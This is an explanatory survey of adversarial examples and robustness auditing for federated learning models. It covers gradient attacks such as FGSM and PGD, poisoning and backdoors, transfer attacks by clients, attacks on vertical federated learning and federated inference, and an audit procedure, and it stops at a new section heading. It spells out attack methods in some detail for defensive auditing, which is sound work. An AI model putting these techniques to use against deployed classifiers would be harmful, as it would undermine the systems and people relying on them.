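# Adversarial examples and robustness audits for federated learning models

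## Federated learning, adversarial examples and the purpose of an audit

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients. A client can be a phone or a whole organisation, such as a hospital or bank. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the change to the model, called an update, to a server, which combines the updates into a shared global model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the approach. The researchers worked at Google and had phones in mind, because useful data on phones, such as messages and photos, is often private and too bulky to upload.

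Like models trained in the ordinary way, federated models can give wrong answers when an attacker makes a small, deliberate change to an input such as a photograph, sentence or recording. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Federated training makes adversarial examples easier to prepare because participants receive working copies of the model. A robustness audit is a planned test of a model against a stated attacker, with recorded evidence and a release decision at the end.

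### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by researchers from 25 institutions, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server picks a sample of eligible clients. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The chosen clients download the current weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and a training program.
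3. Each client runs the program on its own data. Usually this means many small adjustments to the weights, each of which lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are.
4. The server collects the results and may drop clients that are too slow.
5. The server updates the global model, and the next round starts.

Federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, combines the clients' models by a weighted average. Write $S_t$ for the clients that report in round $t$, $n_k$ for the number of training examples on client $k$, and $w_{t+1}^k$ for the weights that client $k$ returns. The new global model is

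$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\,w_{t+1}^k,\qquad n_{S_t}=\sum_{k\in S_t}n_k .$$

If three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples report, their models count for 10%, 30% and 60%. (The original paper prints the sum over all clients and divides by the total number of examples, $n$. That comes to the same thing when everyone takes part; with a sample, the shares have to add up to one over the clients that reported.)

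McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their weights. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. The download in step 2 gives every client that common start. Auditors should care about this download because it also puts a complete copy of the current model on every chosen client's machine.

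The method was attractive mainly because it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than the standard alternative of sending a gradient after every step. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as the most widely used way of combining updates.

Keyboard prediction is the best-documented use. According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, federated learning has become the default way to train the on-device language models of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, from user data. Xu and Zhang (2025) describe newer work on Gboard in *Synthetic and federated*. Apple adopted federated learning in iOS 13 for its own keyboard and for recognising the phrase "Hey Siri". Hospital imaging is the usual example with institutions as clients, but Avent and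 colleagues listed medical segmentation (marking out an organ or a tumour in a scan, for example) among applications that people had "proposed or described", not among the products then in service.

Federations of phones and federations of institutions such as hospitals differ in size and in how often each client takes part. For phones, Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round over 500 to 10,000 rounds, with most devices taking part at most once. A federation of institutions has perhaps 2 to 100 clients, and most of them join every round. One dishonest participant therefore makes up a much larger share of a federation of institutions than of a federation of phones.

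### Non-IID data

Most training methods assume that data are independent and identically distributed (IID), so any batch of examples looks like a random draw from the whole. Client data break this assumption because, for example, one person's phone holds that person's photos. McMahan and colleagues define the non-IID setting as one where the average loss on one client's data, $F_k(w)$, may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the loss over everyone's data, $f(w)$.

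Avent and colleagues sort the differences between clients into five kinds:

- The inputs differ: people write the same words with different slants and stroke widths.
- The labels differ in frequency: kangaroos turn up in Australia and in zoos.
- The same label covers different inputs: a parked car in winter is under snow in some places and not in others.
- The same input carries different labels: two people finish the same sentence in different ways.
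- The amounts of data differ, sometimes vastly.

Real federations probably mix all of these, but researchers usually simulate clients by splitting an existing dataset by label, so that one client gets mostly images of cats and another mostly trucks. Results from these experiments may not carry over to clients that differ in other ways.

When the same input has different correct answers on different clients, no single model can be right for all of them. The usual remedy is to give each client a personalised model, a version of the global model adapted to that client's data. An auditor may therefore have to audit many related models instead of one.

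### Adversarial examples

Such attacks are older than the deep networks that made them famous. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email would get it past a linear spam filter and leave the message readable. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces it further back, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988.

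In 2013 two groups independently framed the attack as an optimisation problem. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" and found image changes that people hardly notice. They also found that the same altered image often fools networks with a different architecture or different training data. Because of this effect, called transfer, an attacker can sometimes create adversarial examples without using the target model. The other group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), published *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013 and went online some years later. They offered their attack to designers as a way to see how classifiers hold up before choosing between them, which is most of what an audit does.

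The formal definition needs a model with weights $\theta$, an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and a loss $L$. The attacker looks for the change

$$\delta^\star=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

If the model classifies $x$ correctly and $x+\delta^\star$ wrongly, then $x+\delta^\star$ is an adversarial example. The attacker maximizes the loss only as a way to cause this error. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that the test allows, measured by the norm $\|\delta\|$. The common $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the biggest change to any single input value, so for an image with brightness values between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon=8/255$ lets each value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

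**The gradient sign attack.** Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a way to get a good $\delta$ in one step. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attack throws away the gradient's size, keeps its sign, and moves every pixel by the full budget:

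$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.25$ on handwritten digits, this gave one neural network an error rate of 89.4%, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A budget of 0.25 is large enough for people to see the change, but they can still read the digit.

**Projected gradient descent (PGD).** One big step overshoots when the loss curves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the iterated version the standard attack. It starts at a random point within the budget, takes a small step of size $\alpha$ in the gradient's sign direction, pulls any value that has strayed too far back to the edge of the budget, and repeats:

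$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for the step that pulls the input back into the allowed region. Because PGD can get stuck, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They did not rule out rare points with much higher loss that the search never reaches, and an auditor who reports a PGD result cannot rule them out either.

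It may seem odd that changes this small do anything. Goodfellow and colleagues explain it by arithmetic on a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01 and that the attacker moves every value by 8/255 in whichever direction lowers the score. The score falls by

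$$3{,}072\times 0.01\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 0.96 .$$

The image's score drops from +0.5 to −0.46, which changes its predicted class, although no pixel has visibly changed. The effect grows with the number of inputs. For a 64 by 64 pixel image, with weights of the same size, the score would shift by almost 4. If each value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically shifts by only about 0.017. Training a model on noisy images therefore does little to protect it from the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of the attack's size, and the gradient sign attack still caused errors on 86.2% of the images.

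It is less clear how far the arithmetic explains deep networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues supposed are close to linear around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to the next. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many pieces, and the gradient sign direction tended to cross more of them than a random direction did. The linear example is therefore best read only as proof that many invisible changes can add up.

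### Attacks on inputs and attacks on training

The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not its weights. Poisoning attacks happen during training. The attacker can tamper with training examples or their labels, which is called data poisoning, or with the weights directly, which is called model poisoning. Federated learning is vulnerable to model poisoning because the server accepts updates from clients whose data it cannot inspect.

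A backdoor is a kind of poisoning that a trigger in the model's input activates after training. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars and gets the model to label them "bird". Anyone who later puts the mark on a picture of a green car gets the same label. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data.

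To test for evasion, an auditor needs the finished model and some labelled inputs, while testing for poisoning requires access to the training process, or at least a way to search for unknown triggers. A model can pass either test and fail the other. The two problems can also overlap, because a client could poison training specifically to make the model easier to evade.

Research on federated security focuses mostly on training. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) places most threats to performance there, but it also lists the end users of a deployed service as possible adversaries, since they have access to the final model. A client who plans an evasion attack is easy to overlook because they can follow the rules, return an honest update every time, and keep the model.

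### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, or work on a substitute model. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights.

An attacker can craft adversarial examples without the model's weights. One way is to train a surrogate model on similar data, use PGD to craft examples that fool it, and rely on them transferring to the target. Another is to query the target repeatedly and estimate from its outputs how to change the input. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Usage of the terms varies a little. Biggio and Roli count an attack through a surrogate as grey-box if the attacker knows which features the model uses. They also note that attackers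 almost always know something about the target, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows at least that its inputs are pixels.

White-box access is a realistic assumption in federated learning. Avent and colleagues say that pure black-box conditions generally do not hold because the server broadcasts the model. They also describe a case specific to federated learning, the "stale" white box, in which a client who took part in one intermediate round has the exact weights from that round but not the final ones. An audit should measure how well attacks developed on an old copy transfer to the released model.

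### Adversarial training and the two scores

The standard repair is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write its objective in one line:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack from the definition above. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the examples that attack produces. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch, adjusts the weights to classify the perturbed examples correctly, and then attacks the updated model on the next batch.

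Adversarial training works, up to a point. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, training with the one-step attack cut the error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. In 2017 the best networks of Mądry and colleagues kept 89% accuracy on digits under their strongest attacks, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Those figures are historical, but the method still has the same drawbacks. Running the attack inside the training loop takes a lot of computation, accuracy on unaltered inputs usually drops, and the protection mostly covers the type of change used in training. In federated learning, non-IID data and phones with little computing power add further difficulties.

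People mix up two measures of how a model performs under attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct inputs that the attack turns into errors. If a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test inputs and an attack turns 540 of those 900 into errors, the robust accuracy is 36% and the attack success rate is 60%.

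- Attack success rate: 540 / 900 = 60%.
- Robust accuracy: (900 − 540) / 1,000 = 36%.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate do not add up to 100% because their denominators differ. With ordinary accuracy $A$ and attack success rate $R$, robust accuracy is $A(1-R)$, here $0.9\times0.4$, or 36%. A weaker model that classifies only 600 of 1,000 inputs correctly and gets 40% of those wrong under attack has the same robust accuracy. It would look better on attack success rate alone, which does not show how many inputs a model gets wrong before any attack. An audit should report ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate, along with the attack and the budget used.

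### Three meanings of "undetectable"

"Undetectable" has at least three meanings, and papers and product claims often call an attack undetectable without saying who or what fails to detect it.

In the original sense of the term, an adversarial example is an input changed in a way that people do not notice, and the perturbation budget is a rough proxy for this. Real attackers may not bother to hide their changes. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples from 4,600 inputs that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using gradients.

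An attack can go unnoticed during training because the server finds nothing odd in the updates. Avent and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker with 10% of the devices planted a backdoor despite anomaly detectors at the server. The poisoned updates looked much like ordinary ones. If a client appears honest and only keeps a copy of the model, its updates contain nothing to detect.

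**An automatic detector does not flag the input.** Some systems screen inputs before the model classifies them. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner showed how to bypass ten such detection methods, so a detector needs testing against attackers who know about it.

An attack can be undetectable in one sense but not in another. An automatic filter may miss a sticker on a road sign that any driver can see, and may flag an image that no person would question. Anyone who claims that an attack is undetectable, or that a defence detects it, needs to state which sense they mean and test for it.

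### What an audit is for, and its steps

Biggio and Roli recommend that designers look for weaknesses before deployment rather than wait for attacks to expose them. Designers identify the threats, simulate the attacks, add countermeasures where necessary, and repeat the cycle. Biggio and Roli illustrate the benefit with two hypothetical classifiers. The second is more accurate on clean data, so a designer who tested only on clean data would choose it. But its accuracy falls faster as the simulated attack gets stronger, and the first becomes the better choice.

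For a federated model the case for testing early is stronger, because the server cannot recall copies that clients have already downloaded. The audit runs in this order:

1. Define the attacker: what they want, what they know of the model, whether they took part in training, and what they can change.
2. Set limits on input changes for each kind of data, so that an altered image, text or recording still deserves its original label.
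3. Run the attacks where the data lie. Clients test on their own examples and return results, not inputs.
4. Look for the weakest cases among clients, classes and personalised models, and where possible establish a certified radius, a distance around an input within which the prediction provably does not change.
5. Repair what fails, then run the same attacks again.
6. Test the repaired model against attacks that played no part in the repair, including attacks designed around its defences.
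7. Decide whether to release the model, against thresholds set down before the results came in. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk, because it depends on the use, so whoever releases the model has to choose the level and answer for it.

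## Deciding which attackers to test for

An audit result holds only for the kind of attacker in the test. A model that withstands a stranger may fail completely against one of its own clients, so the auditor has to describe the attacker in writing before running anything. This description, the threat model, needs at least four entries:

- Goal: does any wrong answer count as a success, or only a particular one, and whose predictions does the attacker want to change?
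- Knowledge: does the attacker have the final weights, weights from an earlier round, only the architecture, or only the model's outputs?
- Data: can the attacker use one client's data, the pooled data of several clients, or only public data that resembles it?
- Position: did the attacker take part in training, for how long, and did they follow the rules?

For a shared spam filter, the entries might read: "A current client wants its messages to get past the other clients' filters. It has the final weights and its own mail, and it followed the rules throughout training." Somebody else could build a test from that description, but a label such as "black-box" is too vague. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses "black-box" in its threat model and "gray-box" in its experiments for what appears to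 be the same attacker, a client with its own data and its own local model.

The attacker's position largely determines the other entries. An outsider can only query the model or train a surrogate on any data it can find. If all clients share one global model, a current client has the exact weights it wants to attack. A former client has only an older copy, the "stale" white box that Avent and colleagues described.

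A client who behaves well during training and attacks after release may have the final weights. Even if the software prevented the client from reading them, the client still has some of the training data and can train a surrogate model on it.

Evasion also takes fewer people than poisoning. Xiong and colleagues note that studies of poisoning often let the attacker control 10% to 25% of the clients. For an app with a billion users, 10% would be 100 million phones. An evasion attacker may need only one. (Clients who tamper with training to make evasion easier call for a separate test.)

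### Attacks with a client's own copy

In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023) measured how well clients can fool each other with what they call internal evasion attacks.

Researchers divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 simulated clients and trained models in three ways. With federated averaging, all clients share one model. With local training, each client trains its own model on only its own data. With FedEM, a method for training personalised models, the clients jointly train three component models, and each client mixes them in its own proportions.

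Every client then used its own model to attack every other client with 10 steps of PGD. Each attack could change an image by at most 4.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared changes. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, shifts each by about 0.08, or 21 of the 255 brightness steps if the values run from 0 to 1. For comparison, an external attacker used a separate model, trained by federated averaging from a different random seed.

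| Training method | What an internal attacker has | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under internal attack | Accuracy under external attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | The victim's exact weights (white-box) | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Local training | Only its own model (black-box) | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| FedEM | A related model with a different mix (grey-box) | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

In these results, sharing a model raised accuracy from 0.38 to 0.93 because each client benefited from everyone's data, but it also gave every client the gradients of every other client's model. Personalised models carried an intermediate risk because the attacker's model is similar to the victim's but not identical.

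Kim and colleagues checked this explanation by measuring how far apart the decision boundaries of two clients' models lie in the direction of an adversarial example. The average distance was 0 for the shared model, 4.48 for FedEM and 24.0 for local training. Attacks transferred less well as the distance between boundaries increased.

The local models are not a practical alternative, though. Their accuracy fell only to 0.33 under attack, but it was just 0.38 on clean images, and few people would release a classifier that gets most of those wrong.

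In this comparison, the clean score comes from the victim's data, while the attacked score comes from altered versions of the attacker's data. A local model might do worse on another client's images even if nobody altered them, because the clients' data differ. The fall from 0.38 to 0.33 therefore doesn't measure the attack alone. An audit should score the same inputs before and after the attack.

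The trade-off doesn't appear on every dataset. On a fake-news classification task, local training beat the shared model on both clean accuracy (0.79 against 0.61) and accuracy under internal attack (0.23 against 0.00). On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy ranged only from 0.29 to 0.34, and no method kept more than 0.04 under internal attack. Sharing a model consistently helped the attacker in these experiments, but it didn't always improve clean accuracy much.

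The choice of attacker matters even more once a model has had adversarial training. The adversarially trained shared model scored 0.77 on CIFAR-10 under external attack and 0.30 under internal attack. On fake news it scored 0.61 under external attack, exactly its clean accuracy, and 0.00 under internal attack. An auditor who tested only outsiders would have found no weakness at all in a model that any client could defeat. (Kim and colleagues propose a defence, pFedDef, that combines adversarial training with personalisation.)

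Clients can also attack together. When up to three clients with different kinds of data averaged their perturbations, their attacks on undefended FedEM models succeeded more often. An audit of personalised models should therefore test for attacks by small groups as well as by single clients.

### Attackers who kept only their data

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2024) studies clients who behave well during training and never see the finished model's weights. After training, these clients pool their data to train a surrogate model, hoping that adversarial examples made against it will transfer to the finished model.

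To measure this, Li and her co-authors would need to leave out images that tell us nothing about transfer.

 Li and colleagues therefore count only the images that both models classify correctly and that fool the surrogate once altered. Write $s_1$ for the inputs that the surrogate gets right, $s_2$ for those whose altered version it gets wrong, and $s_3$ and $s_4$ for the same two sets on the target model. In both $s_2$ and $s_4$, the altered version is the one made on the surrogate. The transfer rate is

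$$\text{transfer rate}=\frac{|s_1\cap s_2\cap s_3\cap s_4|}{|s_1\cap s_2\cap s_3|}.$$

Suppose the surrogate and the target both classify 700 of 1,000 images correctly. The attack fools the surrogate on 600 of those, and 450 of the 600 also fool the target. The transfer rate is 450/600, or 75%. A poor surrogate can have a high transfer rate based on very few images, so an audit should report the target's robust accuracy alongside the transfer rate.

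The main experiment split CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 clients, which gives each client 500 training images. The attack was 10-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and both models were ResNet50, a common image network. The transfer rate depended on how many clients pooled their data:

| Share of clients whose data the attacker has | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.49% |
| 10% | 57.69% |
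| 30% | 83.91% |
| 100% | 68.94% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, over 80% with 3% of the clients' data. That result used AutoAttack, a set of stronger attacks, instead of plain PGD. The introduction gives 81% and 85% for AutoAttack in a sentence about 5% and 7% of clients, so the exact share of clients behind each figure is uncertain. Better training also helps the attacker. With a pretrained surrogate and automatically varied training images, a single client's transfer rate rose from about 3% to 36%.

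The surrogate trained on 30% of the data worked better than the one trained on all of it. Li and colleagues suggest that a surrogate with little data is a bad classifier, while one with plenty of data differs from the target mainly because it was trained centrally. To test this, they split the attacker's data into simulated clients and trained the surrogate by federated learning. Its transfer rate then kept rising with more data and reached 99%.

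These percentages don't carry over directly to phones. One percent of a large phone federation could be millions of people, and this experiment doesn't show whether the share of the data or the amount matters more. The threat is clearer for institutions. In a federation of 10 clients, one attacker had a transfer rate above 60%, and two reached 90%. But these clients had evenly mixed data, and a hospital with unusual patients might train a less useful surrogate.

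Attackers who took part in training seem to have an advantage. Adversarial examples transferred better from surrogates trained on the clients' actual training data than from surrogates trained on fresh data from the same distribution, and a surrogate trained on CIFAR-100 was ineffective against a CIFAR-10 model.

The evidence on former clients is thinner. Li and colleagues saved copies of a model after 20, 40 and 60 epochs (passes through the data) of a run that lasted about 75, and used them to attack the final model. The transfer rates were 89.98%, 91.45% and 94.66%, which suggests that old copies remain useful to attackers. But their white-box comparison figure, 91.48%, is identical to their result for attacks transferred from one centrally trained model to another, so the saved copies may also come from a centrally trained model rather than a federated one. An auditor can measure the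 risk for a particular federation by saving the global model at several rounds and using each copy to attack the release candidate.

### Whether federation makes a model more robust

Li and colleagues also compared federated and central models under white-box attack, and the answer depended on when they stopped training. These are their results for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training:

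| Model | Clean accuracy, stopped early | Robust accuracy, stopped early | Clean accuracy, fully trained | Robust accuracy, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 81.23% | 23.27% | 89.46% | 46.09% |
| Federated | 80.05% | 36.44% | 81.05% | 39.11% |

When the two models were about equally accurate on clean images, the federated model was 13 points more robust. With full training, the central model was 7 points more robust and also more accurate on clean images. A smaller network showed the same reversal.

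Li and colleagues put more weight on the comparison at equal accuracy, since a model that classifies more clean images correctly has more correct answers to lose under attack. But early stopping halved the central model's robust accuracy and lowered the federated model's by less than 3 points. The comparison is between a central model partway through training and a federated model near the end of it, so it can't separate the effect of federation from the effect of longer training.

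Federation doesn't always reduce robustness. On ImageNet200, a larger and more realistic set of photographs, the federated model did better both when training was stopped early (38.31% against 31.20%) and when it was fully trained (41.13% against 32.84%).

Much of the apparent protection that federation gives against transferred examples comes from the attacker using the wrong kind of surrogate. Examples made on a central surrogate transferred to a federated model 71.94% of the time and to another central model 91.48% of the time, but examples made on one federated model transferred to another 99.83% of the time. Transfer from central surrogates also tended to fall as the server averaged more clients per round. An attacker can get a better surrogate by simulating a federation, so an audit shouldn't give a model any credit for being federated and should test the version that people will use.

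### What differences between clients can predict

If similar models share weaknesses, an auditor could try to predict from the clients' data which clients can attack each other. Xiong and colleagues give a theorem on this for FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that penalises the distance between a client's model and the global one. In their setting, the attacker is a current or former client $A$ that uses its own model to make an adversarial example $x'$ and sends it to a victim $V$.

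They measure transfer by the gap between the two models' losses on $x'$. A small gap means that an input with a high loss on the attacker's model also has a high loss on the victim's. The proof bounds the gap in three steps:

1. Assume that the loss changes by at most $\iota$ times the change in the weights. The loss gap is then at most $\iota\|w_A-w_V\|$.
2. Both clients start the round from the same global model, so the distance between their weights starts at zero.
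3. Each local training step can stretch the existing distance by a factor $b$ and add a new amount that depends on how much the clients' label proportions differ.

After $m$ local steps with learning rate $\eta$, this gives

$$|L(w_A,x',y)-L(w_V,x',y)|\le \iota\,\eta\,G\,D\sum_{l=0}^{m-1}b^l,\qquad D=\sum_c|p_A(c)-p_V(c)|,$$

where $G$ is the largest gradient along the way and $p_A(c)$ is the share of the attacker's examples with label $c$. If the attacker has half cats and half dogs and the victim has 90% cats and 10% dogs, $D$ is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

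The printed theorem differs from this formula in two places. It adds the label term to the sum over training steps, although the proof multiplies them. It also takes the absolute value of the summed label differences, which is always zero because both sets of proportions sum to 1. The experiments use $D$ as defined here.

Even in the corrected form, a small bound can guarantee that an attack works, but a large one doesn't guarantee that it fails. Take a ten-class model with the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the correct label. A loss above $\ln 10\approx2.3$ guarantees a wrong answer, because some other label must then have a higher probability. Suppose $x'$ has a loss of 5 on the attacker's model. If the bound is 2, the victim's loss is at least 3, and the attack must succeed. If the bound is 4, the victim's loss could be anything from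 1 to 9, so the attack may or may not work.

A small bound can therefore prove that a client is in danger, but a client with a large bound isn't necessarily safe. The bound will often be large. With $b=1.1$ and 100 local steps, the sum alone is about 138,000.

The proof also assumes that clients differ only in how often each label occurs. Two hospitals with the same share of tumours but different scanners would have $D=0$, and the formula would wrongly imply that their models are identical.

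Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on transfer for a simplified model and show that the bound falls as client data become more varied. This doesn't establish their conclusion that transfer falls as well, because transfer can stay high when its lower bound drops.

The experiments by Xiong and colleagues support a moderate link. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the rank correlation between label difference and loss gap was above 0.4 and 0.5. Yet undefended FedProx models scored below 1% under all four attacks they tried, whether the clients had similar or different label proportions. The differences changed the losses but didn't save the models. (Their own defence filters the inputs and adds adversarial training.)

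An auditor with too many pairs of clients to test can use label differences to decide where to start, testing the pairs with the most similar data first. But the auditor shouldn't clear the remaining pairs without testing them.

### Products that hide the model

Li and colleagues object that white-box tests are unrealistic for products such as Gboard. They argue that the provider can encrypt or enclose the local training, so an attacker would have to break the app or intercept and decrypt its traffic to get the model. This is a reasonable point about effort, but they didn't test how much an attacker would need.

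A phone that makes predictions offline has to store the model in some form, so an attacker who owns the phone can try to extract it. Once one person succeeds, they can give copies to everyone else. Institutions can often get the model more easily. A bank that runs the training program on its own servers may be able to read the weights without bypassing any protections.

Hiding the weights also does not affect the surrogate attack, as Li and colleagues' own experiments show. An audit of a hidden model should therefore report two results, one for an attacker who has extracted the weights and one for an attacker with a surrogate. The owner may argue that the second result should count for more, but should drop the first only with evidence that skilled people tried and failed to extract the weights.

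### Vertical federated learning

The clients discussed so far hold complete examples and can make predictions alone. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features of the same cases. A bank might know a customer's income while a payment company knows their spending. Each party runs its own local model on its own features, and a coordinator combines their outputs into one prediction. A dishonest party can therefore interfere with every prediction it contributes to.

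Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, describe a particularly damaging form of this, the adversarial dominating input. An ordinary adversarial example changes the prediction for one case. A dominating input from one party forces the same prediction almost regardless of what the other parties supply. In practice, they count an input $x_A$ as dominating if

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[F(x_A,x_B^i)=\text{target}\big]\ge 95\%,$$

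where $F$ is the joint prediction and $x_B^1,\dots,x_B^n$ are the other party's test inputs. A payment company could use one to get a high credit score for a customer whatever the bank's records show. It might also earn more, since some federations pay parties according to how much their data contribute.

The attacker doesn't need the other party's model or training data. It can recruit a few customers whose records it knows, observe the joint predictions for them, and use those predictions to estimate how to change its own features. In a test on handwritten digits, 20 known examples were enough.

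Pang and colleagues then limited each change to the normal variance of the feature. The attack raised the share of the attacker's inputs that were dominating from 2.63% to 91.3% on CIFAR-10, about a 35-fold increase. On credit data, the share roughly doubled, from 25.0% to 54.1%. The credit data started higher because the model had only two possible answers.

This problem doesn't arise in the same way when every client holds the full model, because nobody else contributes to its predictions.

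*On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a party that follows the rules during training and tampers only with live predictions. The party infers some labels from the gradients it received, trains a surrogate model of the rest of the system, and prepares one fixed change to its data and one to its local model. Because the same changes work on any input, the attack adds little delay.

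When every prediction was attacked, accuracy fell by an average of 34.49 percentage points across four datasets. On credit-card fraud data, it fell from 97.97% to 48.64%. When half of all predictions were altered, three existing detectors caught an average of 29.28% of the altered predictions.

Huang and colleagues propose recomputing a random sample of predictions using protected hardware that a dishonest party can't alter. They report a 99.99% chance of catching the party once it tampers with more than 5.4% of predictions. This protects well against widespread tampering, but a fraudster may care about only a few transactions. The chance that 166 random checks miss every false prediction is about 0.01% if 5.4% of predictions are false, but 85% if one in 1,000 is false. An audit should also test for a party that cheats rarely and chooses which predictions to falsify.

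With more than two parties, the auditor also has to decide which ones to treat as dishonest. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao and Li, 2024) leaves that choice to the attacker, who learns from earlier attempts which group of clients is best to corrupt. The paper treats this as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. Ten parties contain 120 possible groups of three, so an auditor who tests whichever group is convenient could easily miss the most damaging one.

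### Federated inference

In federated inference, each client keeps its own separately trained model. A server sends every client the same input and combines their answers, usually a probability for each label. A dishonest client can return any probabilities it likes without altering the input, so the attacker's budget is the number of corrupted clients instead of $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the server averages the answers of 17 clients, and 4 of them put all their probability on the same wrong label. That label will beat the correct one whenever the 13 honest clients favour the correct label over it by an average of less than 4/13, or about 31 percentage points.

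Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues tested this arrangement in *Robust Federated Inference* (2025), with 17 clients, 4 of them corrupted, and six kinds of attack. Under the worst attack, plain averaging had 24.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values before averaging, had 27.2%. Even a result close to the honest clients' average can give a different answer when two labels are nearly tied. If the honest average is 50% to 49%, moving one point from the first label to the second reverses the answer. A combining network that they trained against such attacks reached 48.2%.

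Four of the six attacks assumed the attacker knew how the server combines the answers, and one of these four produced the worst results for plain averaging. An auditor who tests only crude false answers will probably overestimate how robust the system is.

### Attackers to include for each kind of deployment

Every threat model should include an outsider, since anyone who can supply an input can try to alter it. Which other attackers to test for depends on what the clients hold and what they contribute to a prediction.

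| Deployment | Attackers the audit must include | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model whose weights clients can read | A current client with the final weights; a former client with weights from earlier rounds; an outsider with a surrogate or queries | Kim and colleagues |
| One shared model hidden inside an app | Clients who train a surrogate on their own or pooled data; someone who has extracted the weights, unless serious attempts at extraction have failed; an outsider | Li and colleagues |
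| One shared model among a few institutions | A member with the final weights; a former member with an old copy; one or two members who train a surrogate on their data; an outsider | Kim and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| Personalised models | Each client using its own version against others, starting with clients whose data are similar; small groups that combine their attacks; a former client; an outsider | Kim and colleagues; Xiong and colleagues |
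| Vertical federated learning | Any party that alters its features or local model at prediction time, including one that does so rarely; the most damaging group of parties; an outsider who can change the records | Pang and colleagues; Huang and colleagues; Yao and Li |
| Federated inference | A stated number of clients that return false answers, with and without knowledge of how the server combines them; an outsider who alters the input | Dhasade and colleagues |

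## Setting limits on input changes for images, text and audio

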